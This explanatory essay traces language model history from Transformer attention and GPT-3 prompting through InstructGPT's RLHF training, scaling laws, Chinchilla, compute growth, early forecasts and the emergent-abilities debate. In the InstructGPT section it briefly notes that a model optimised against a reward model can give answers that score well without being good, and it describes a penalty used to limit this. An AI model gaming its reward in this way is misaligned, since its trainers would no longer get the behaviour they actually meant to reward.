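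Dividing by √*d* matters more when keys are long, because the scores then tend to be large. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and a small change in the parameters would hardly alter the result. This would make it hard to tell how to adjust the parameters during training, much as the perceptron's abrupt threshold did.

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these calculations side by side, each with its own parameters, so that a token could draw on different words for different purposes. A small ordinary neural network then processed each token's combined result. Their Transformer performed these two steps six times, and GPT-3 performs similar steps 96 times.

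### From fine-tuning to prompting

Vaswani's team built the Transformer for translation, with one half that read a sentence and another that wrote its translation. In 2018 OpenAI kept only the writing half and trained it to continue text from books, producing GPT-1, short for generative pretrained Transformer. Pretraining on plain text reduced the need for labelled examples, but Brown and colleagues explain that fine-tuning still typically took thousands of them, and often a new set for each task.

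GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with roughly 100 million for GPT-1. Its developers tried giving it tasks only in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and the results were mostly poor. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) describes it as a much bigger GPT-2 with no fundamental change in design. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

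With GPT-3, prompting began to work well. A user could write the following and leave the last line unfinished:

```
Translate English to French:
dog => chien
bread => pain
cheese =>
```

The most likely continuation is "fromage", because that completes the pattern. Including a few examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. With one example it is called one-shot, and with none, zero-shot. The examples do not change the model's parameters, so they affect only the text in which they appear.

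On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was higher than that of the best fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 still did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* notes that specially trained models remained ahead on other tests too.

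It is unclear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples and how much they just showed it which familiar task to do. Its training text included some French, so it can hardly have learned to translate from two lines of vocabulary. Brown and colleagues leave the question open, but they tested tasks unlikely to be in the training text, such as using a made-up word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. GPT-3 could do some of these, so it was probably doing more than recognising old tasks.

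### Training a model to follow instructions

GPT-3 continued text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. When a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four possible answers labelled A to D, as in a multiple-choice question.

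Others had already tried to correct this with instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. In 2021 researchers did so with existing benchmarks. But these were mostly tasks that a computer can mark, such as sorting texts into categories, while OpenAI's customers mainly wanted new text or ideas. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired about 40 contractors and used the kinds of request that customers actually sent. Their training, which produced InstructGPT, had three steps:

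1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set contained about 13,000 prompts.
2. **A model of preferences.** For about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI took between four and nine answers from its models and had a contractor rank them. It then trained a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
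3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training procedure made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers, and ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. It scores both answers in a pair and turns the difference between the scores, *x*, into a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) that a person would prefer the first answer. If the first answer is the preferred one and scores 2, and the other scores 1, then *x* is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss, so the scores gradually come to match the rankings.

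A reward model saves human effort because it can score any number of new answers without a contractor. But it only approximates contractors' judgments, so a language model trained heavily to raise its scores may produce answers that score well without being good. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved too far from the one trained on demonstrations. They also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because the new training had worsened results on several benchmarks.

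Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had such a prompt. The additional training of this larger InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

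The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied training data, and many of the prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT. Both facts could have favoured it. But its lead over GPT-3 was about the same when new contractors judged the answers, and it also did well on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The finding is therefore a sound measure of what people like. It does not show that the small model knew as much as the large one, and on a test of truthfulness the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Even the largest InstructGPT could accept a false premise, and it offered several theories when a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

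OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies. Some of the chatbot's habits, including its long-windedness, can be traced to the trainers, who tended to prefer longer answers that looked more thorough.

OpenAI had not always used all three steps in the models it offered to developers. According to a blog post by the data company Scale, quoted by VentureBeat, one earlier GPT-3.5 model was trained on human demonstrations and highly rated answers. Only its successor, released just before ChatGPT, used full reinforcement learning. Many people who found the earlier models unremarkable had therefore tried models trained somewhat differently from ChatGPT.

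### Was ChatGPT innovative?

Most of what went into ChatGPT was years or decades old when it appeared in November 2022:

| Ingredient | Date | Developed at |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text from its statistics | 1948 | Bell Labs |
| Chatting with a program in English | 1966 | MIT |
| Learning a language model from a large body of text | late 1970s | IBM |
| Backpropagation | 1970–1986 | several places |
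| Neural language model | 2003 | Montreal |
| Attention | 2014 | Montreal |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google |
| RLHF | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Pretraining a Transformer to continue text | 2018 | OpenAI |
| Few-shot prompting of a very large model | 2020 | OpenAI |
| RLHF for instructions of all kinds | early 2022 | OpenAI |
| The GPT-3.5 model underneath | early 2022 | OpenAI |
| Training conversations written by people playing both sides | 2022 | OpenAI |

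The 2022 entries refine earlier ones. RLHF, for example, began as a way to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and researchers had used it to improve summaries before InstructGPT.

In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this point to a group of executives and journalists. "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative," he said, though he also called it well put together. According to ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, he credited the first neural language model to Bengio, the Transformer to Google and RLHF to DeepMind. The dates support him, except that he gave OpenAI too little credit for RLHF, since its researchers wrote the 2017 paper with DeepMind's.

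People usually reply that combining and refining old parts was itself the advance. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, reported that AI researchers generally agreed with LeCun about the techniques, but argued that this assessment was incomplete. ChatGPT had reached a threshold of reliability, and Meta's two attempts at something similar had not gone well.

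InstructGPT is better evidence for this reply than ChatGPT's popularity, which also owed a lot to its being free and having a chat window. OpenAI had compared models with the same basic design and found that people preferred the answers of a model given a little extra training to those of a model a hundred times larger without it. The improvement was substantial, and nobody could have deduced its extent from a list of the techniques used. But OpenAI had published the method in March 2022, so LeCun was also right that there was no great secret behind ChatGPT.

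LeCun, who worked for one of OpenAI's competitors, had less support for his claim that OpenAI was "not particularly an advance compared to the other labs, at all". Google and Anthropic opened rival chatbots to users by the end of March 2023, which suggests that they were close behind. But that month OpenAI also released GPT-4, which scored more than ten points above any competitor's published result on MMLU.

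LeCun was sceptical about how far the refinements could go. In a tweet quoted by Digital Trends, he wrote that RLHF "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes without actually fixing the problem". OpenAI's own figures fit that description, since InstructGPT invented material about half as often as GPT-3 but still did so in a fifth of cases. By March 2026 LeCun was executive chair of AMI Labs, a company founded on the view that language models are the wrong tool for building truly intelligent systems (Nolan, 2026).

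That view may be right, but ChatGPT's use of older techniques is no evidence for it. A system built from familiar parts can still do new things. GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 couldn't, mainly because it was larger.

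## Why did making models larger work, and who expected it to?

OpenAI had reason to think that making GPT-3 much larger than GPT-2 would make it better. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared, a team mostly from the company published measurements showing that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows. By then, a few people had expected for years that progress would come from greater size and computing power, but in 2022 most researchers still doubted that these would be enough.

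### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, using web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured each model's loss on pages it had not seen. When a model had plenty of training text, a short formula predicted the result:

L(*N*) = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076

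*L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that turn tokens and their positions into vectors. The large constant depends on how the program splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, sets how quickly the loss falls as *N* grows.

A formula like this is called a power law. Multiplying *N* by ten lowers the loss by the same proportion at any starting size, in this case by 16%, since 10^−0.076 is 0.84. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for 15 billion. Because the loss is an average of negative logarithms of probabilities, we can convert these figures back into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token, which rises from 10% to 14.5%.

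That is a modest gain for a model ten times larger, and halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. But the trend was so regular that a company could estimate the loss of an expensive model by training small, cheap ones. The power law for model size held over a millionfold range. Similar laws held for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050 when developers divided it well between model size and text.

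The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers. Loss on books and Wikipedia also fell along with loss on the web pages, so the larger models were learning more than the quirks of one collection.

Kaplan and colleagues knew the trends had to end, because no model can predict text perfectly. They calculated that their laws for compute and for training text would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though they thought the parameter count could be off by a factor of ten either way. They had no theory of why the laws held, and compared them to the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear.

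### How Chinchilla beat a model four times its size

The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. For two years companies largely followed this approach, building ever larger models but training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
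|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla came from a DeepMind team that had found this advice to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with this formula:

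L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

- L is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is 1.69, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. *A* is 406.4 and the exponent *a* is 0.34.
- *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. *B* is 410.7 and the exponent *b* is 0.28.

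Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the network forwards and four for backpropagation. Gopher and Chinchilla therefore needed roughly the same compute, between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations, and the formula shows how differently they used it:

| Part of the loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| *A*/*N*ᵃ (size) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| *B*/*D*ᵇ (text) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
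| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by 0.03, but training on more text lowered it by 0.09.

This small difference of 0.05 came with a clear difference in test scores. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. Forecasters in the 2021 contest had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. DeepMind passed that in March 2022 with no more training compute than it had used for Gopher. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

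The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the training procedure slightly, and its own small-scale tests showed that this helped. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues had used models of up to 16 billion parameters to predict that a model near Chinchilla's size would beat Gopher, and when they built Chinchilla, it did.

They traced the 2020 error partly to the schedule, set in advance, by which developers shrink the size of each correction as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every run and measured losses partway through, which made short training runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, and the best balance between model size and training data shifts as models grow.

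The constants in the formula are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how fast the best model size grows with compute. The formula gave an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, below the ranges from the other two methods, which started at 0.462 and 0.488. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work from partly reconstructed data, disputed the published ranges. But all three methods implied that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model.

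### The growth of compute from 2012 to 2023

Scaling laws would have had little effect if nobody could have afforded larger models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, puts the training of AlexNet in 2012 at about 5 × 10^17 operations and that of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. That is an increase of over 40 million times in ten and a half years, or about fivefold a year. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's figure, so the estimate relies on details that the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023. Those details also show where the increase came from:

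| | AlexNet | GPT-4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | about 25,000 | 12,500 times |
| Days of training | 5 to 6 | 90 to 100 | about 17 times |
| Top speed of each chip, in operations per second | 1.6 trillion | 312 trillion | about 200 times |

Chips became much faster, partly because they worked with less precise numbers, but the number of chips grew far more, so computing power grew mainly because of increased spending. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $500 each, whereas Sam Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Engineers also had to learn how to divide one training run among thousands of chips.

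### Who expected it?

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that AI would improve as researchers got access to faster computers. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

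Moravec's date for the hardware was good. A graphics card that went on sale for $1,600 in late 2022 could do about 0.8 × 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, though an operation is not quite the same as one of his instructions. But he had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one, and a machine with his 10^14 operations per second would need a century to train GPT-3. He estimated roughly when capable machines would arrive but didn't explain how anyone would build them.

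In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build in human knowledge, but simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better. He concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He gave no dates and made no forecast about language models. In a 2025 interview, he doubted that they were a good example of his lesson because they learn from what people have written rather than from their own experience.

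Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and later a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in 2014. Presenting his translation network at a conference, he said that success was guaranteed for anyone who trained a very big network on a large dataset. In 2015 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that speech recognition errors fell by about 40% with each tenfold increase in training data. By 2018 Amodei was at OpenAI, where he and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They thought it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the day. Amodei also wrote the 2020 scaling paper with nine others, and Sutskever gave them comments on it. They reported that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue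 to perform better".

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with no laboratory, set out the fullest argument for why lower loss should bring new abilities. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written soon after GPT-3 appeared, he argued that a model first reduces its loss by learning spelling, common phrases and grammar. After that, its remaining errors concern facts, logic and what people in a story know or want. For instance, a model can reliably give a high probability to "408" after "17 × 24 =" only if it can multiply or has memorised the answer. Branwen pointed out that GPT-3 was still small and cheap compared with major scientific projects, and that much larger models were therefore affordable. He criticised researchers for giving scaling so little attention.

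### Checking "What 2026 Looks Like"

None of these people wrote down what would happen year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, did so in August 2021, in a post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It is a story about the future he considered most typical, and these are its main claims about AI:

| Year | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3 is obsolete, and the big companies have similar models that also learn from pictures | Half right. Better models existed, but GPT-4, which accepted pictures, came in March 2023 |
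| 2022 | Companies fine-tune models as chatbots, which are fun but erratic, and intellectuals call them shallow | Right. ChatGPT came out that November |
| 2022 | Programmers get the first libraries for combining prompts | Right. LangChain appeared in October |
| 2023 | The largest models have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train | Mostly right on size and cost, but training took months |
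| 2023 | Hype is extreme, with bitter essays about whether the models understand anything | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 operations | Right, by Epoch AI's estimates |
| 2024 | Hype fades and the number of chatbot users grows more slowly | Wrong. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025 |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Too late. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of an online league in 2022 |
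| 2025 | Reinforcement learning turns pretrained models into agents | Right, and companies had started by 2024 |
| 2026 | Capable AI assistants arrive | Right. Agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more |
| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda | Wrong as described |

The record is impressive for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo was best at predicting how companies would build the models and worst at predicting how the public would respond. Some of his predictions are too vague to count for much, since a new technology nearly always attracts hype and bitter essays. Others are specific, especially the compute figure and the use of reinforcement learning to make agents. When he got the timing wrong, he usually expected developments later than they came, even though few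 people in 2021 expected such fast progress.

### Why most researchers were unpersuaded

A 2022 survey shows how unusual these views were. Julian Michael and his colleagues asked 480 researchers in natural language processing whether larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field this century. Only 17% agreed, far fewer than the 47% that respondents had predicted.

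The doubters had some good reasons. Scaling laws predict loss, and nobody had shown how loss related to abilities such as solving a mathematics problem. Kaplan and colleagues themselves called this important to investigate. When researchers had measured abilities directly, larger models sometimes seemed to do only slightly better. On MATH, a fifteenfold increase in model size had added only 1.5 points. The laws also had no accepted explanation, so the trends might stop at any time.

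Other reasons had less to do with the evidence. Most university researchers could not afford to train a large model, so they could not test the claim themselves. They also had reason to dislike it, because it implied that their ideas would matter less than a company's budget. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, for example into designing the convolutional network. He was right, and the Transformer is another example. But we can't tell from his reply what will happen when someone makes a well-designed network a hundred times larger.

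### Good reasons or luck?

Many people have confidently bet on one approach to AI, and those who turned out to be right are remembered more favorably. Doug Lenat was as sure that millions of hand-written facts would produce intelligence as Sutskever was that large networks would. If enough people make bold predictions, some will be right by chance, so being right is weak evidence that a person had good reasons.

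It is better to ask what each of them knew beforehand. Moravec had a hardware trend and a comparison with the retina, and he could easily have been wrong by decades. Sutton had several historical cases, but he had chosen them himself, and they didn't show that the same would hold for language. Sutskever's 2014 guarantee went well beyond his evidence, which came mainly from image recognition and translation.

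By 2020 the evidence was much better. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* credits a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and his colleagues, also at Baidu, with early evidence that the benefits of scaling were predictable across different tasks. The 2020 scaling laws followed, and GPT-3 tested them almost immediately. It was over a hundred times larger than any model used to fit the laws, and its loss still came out close to the trend, which was unlikely to be luck.

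Believers in scaling had good grounds to expect the loss to keep falling, but weaker grounds to expect that this would produce systems as useful as ChatGPT. Branwen's argument made the second expectation plausible, and the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2 supported it, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. The believers were also wrong about an important detail. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that "big models may be more important than big data", but Chinchilla later outperformed much larger models because it was trained on more data.

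These people did not reach their views independently either. Amodei and Sutskever worked at the same company, and Branwen and Kokotajlo had read its papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

### How much was due to scale?

Chinchilla had already shown that a developer could get a better model from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much such improvements had contributed overall. It used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to work out a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, so that models could be compared even if they had not been tested on the same benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, and the top score rose by about 0.55 points a year.

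Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way helped separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Within these model families, capability rose by about 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of *e*, or 2.72. Among the leading models, capability at a given level of compute was rising by 0.297 points a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is about 6. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

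By this estimate, better methods accounted for just over half of the yearly gain, 0.30 points out of 0.55, and more compute for the rest. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only three families of models. The compute needed may have fallen by as much as fiftyfold a year, or not at all.

"Better methods" here include better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a small scale, newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times over six years, or less than twofold a year, well below the estimate of sixfold.

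One likely reason for the gap is that some improvements help large models more than small ones, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains. A new design might save almost no compute in a small experiment but a great deal in a large training run. Nobody can then divide the credit neatly between the design and the compute, because the design is valuable only to a company with enough compute. The small experiments also left out everything that happens after pretraining.

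Those later stages now matter a great deal. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, and much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues put o3 0.74 points ahead of GPT-4o, which is about 16 months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

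Scaling laws for pretraining do not cover gains of this kind. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Extra compute also has a limited effect without better methods. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that training with five times as much compute adds about 0.27 points, a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

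The early believers may still have been right about pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most newer methods use abilities that come from training a predictor on a vast amount of data. Pachocki also published the losses of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More compute, better methods or both could explain the faster fall.

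Finding better methods takes compute too, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental compute to the power of 0.45. With the same labour, doubling experimental compute would speed up progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli writes that his main conclusion, that experimental compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, does not depend on this equation.

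## Why could overall improvement be predicted but not particular abilities?

Scaling laws let a developer estimate how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it. They don't let the developer predict the model's score on an arithmetic test or whether it will be able to write a working program. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this combination explained much of how AI companies behaved. Companies could spend money on ever larger models with less risk because the improvement in text prediction was predictable, but they had little idea what each new model would be able to do.

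### Sudden gains under a smooth curve

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of scores that hardly moved over a wide range of sizes and then rose quickly:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU (Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
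| Writing short programs (a Google model) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The third example is weaker than the others because 87% of the larger model's programs still failed. The first two compare models of very different sizes. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the second-largest Gopher model had only about 7 billion, so nobody knows how steeply performance rose in between.

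An average can change smoothly even if its parts do not. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. The loss is an average over every token in a huge range of text, and very few of those tokens are answers to sums. Suppose one in a million is. If the model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 80%, the loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.2, but the average falls by only about 0.000004. That change is too small to notice on a graph, even though the model has learned to add. A smooth loss curve could even consist of thousands of such sudden improvements, each at a different model size.

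### What counts as an emergent ability?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to chance until models reach some size, then climb well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper adapts the idea from Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the 2021 forecasting contest, and traces it to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

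Even a model's developers can be misled when scores on a test don't improve with model size. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected the design, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, and suggested training a model of similar size that could use the text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, and its largest version, with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing.

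The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to do clearly better than guessing on MMLU, but Chinchilla, which was trained on much more text, did so with 70 billion. One team found that fine-tuning on instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but soon afterwards another team made it work on much smaller models of a different design.

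### Does the marking create the jump?

Wei and colleagues themselves raised the objection that many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this objection into a mathematical explanation and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting each token right, *p*, then rises smoothly too. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all *n* tokens in the answer right is *p*ⁿ. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, *p* = 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%.

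| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of right digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 95% |

Raising the model's per-digit accuracy from 0.1 to 0.5 adds two correct digits on average, but its test score barely rises above zero. An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 also adds two correct digits, but raises the score by 56 points.

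The same reasoning makes GPT-3's addition scores look less strange. If each answer had three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. This is still a large improvement, but spread over a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size. The calculation is rough because a token can hold several digits and a mistake in carrying affects more than one digit.

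Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. If a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.49, it picks the wrong answer and scores nothing. At 0.51, it scores full marks. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they marked only exact answers as correct, the scores on longer answers jumped. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. They also used more test questions and found that the small models scored above zero. A model that is right 0.2% of the time will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about four times in five.

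Next they looked at the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-bench, the large collection of tests. More than 92% of the jumps occurred under two ways of marking, exact match and multiple choice. Google's LaMDA had jumped on some tasks under multiple-choice marking, and those jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. They could also create jumps where nobody had reported any. A network that reads handwritten digits improves steadily as it grows, but it seems to gain the ability suddenly if it gets credit only for reading ten digits in a row correctly.

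These experiments show that marking can create a jump and probably did in many of the published cases. Schaeffer went further in comments to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper itself said only that some of the claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, and it did not rule out real ones.

### Why a smooth measure may not help

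Jason Wei, who had led the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He pointed out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is a poor measure of whether the model can add. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His team had found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved in small models while their scores stayed flat, but this did not show at what size the scores would rise.

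The choice of a smooth measure can be arbitrary too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so whether it is nearly right depends on what the answer is for.

Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, thought both sides had a point and compared a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle quickly goes from almost nothing to almost certain. Someone who measures the height can tell that success is approaching. But many real tasks require a long series of correct steps, and people may not know what those steps are until they have solved the task. We know that a five-digit answer requires five correct digits, but nobody has a similar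 list of steps for writing a good legal argument.

To explain the surprise of 2021 to 2023, whether people were already following a smooth measure of progress matters more than whether the jumps were "real". A smooth measure found afterwards can explain a jump, but nobody could have used it to see the jump coming. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest predicted exact-answer scores on MATH and had no published curve of partial progress to work from.

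### Jumps that remain

Wei also gave examples in which changing the measure did not remove the jump. In one, models had to convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which spells out how words sound, and the loss itself had a sharp bend. Berti and colleagues include translation from French to English, but this example is less convincing because the jump was in BLEU, a score based on how many short phrases a translation shares with a reference version. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that it can also make steady improvement look like a sudden rise.

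In a later experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Zhengxiao Du and others trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics set GSM8K, scores stayed near guessing until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose sharply. The level was the same for all three sizes, and on MMLU the jump remained when performance was measured with the Brier score. These results tie the ability closely to the loss, but developers can't locate the threshold until some model has crossed it.

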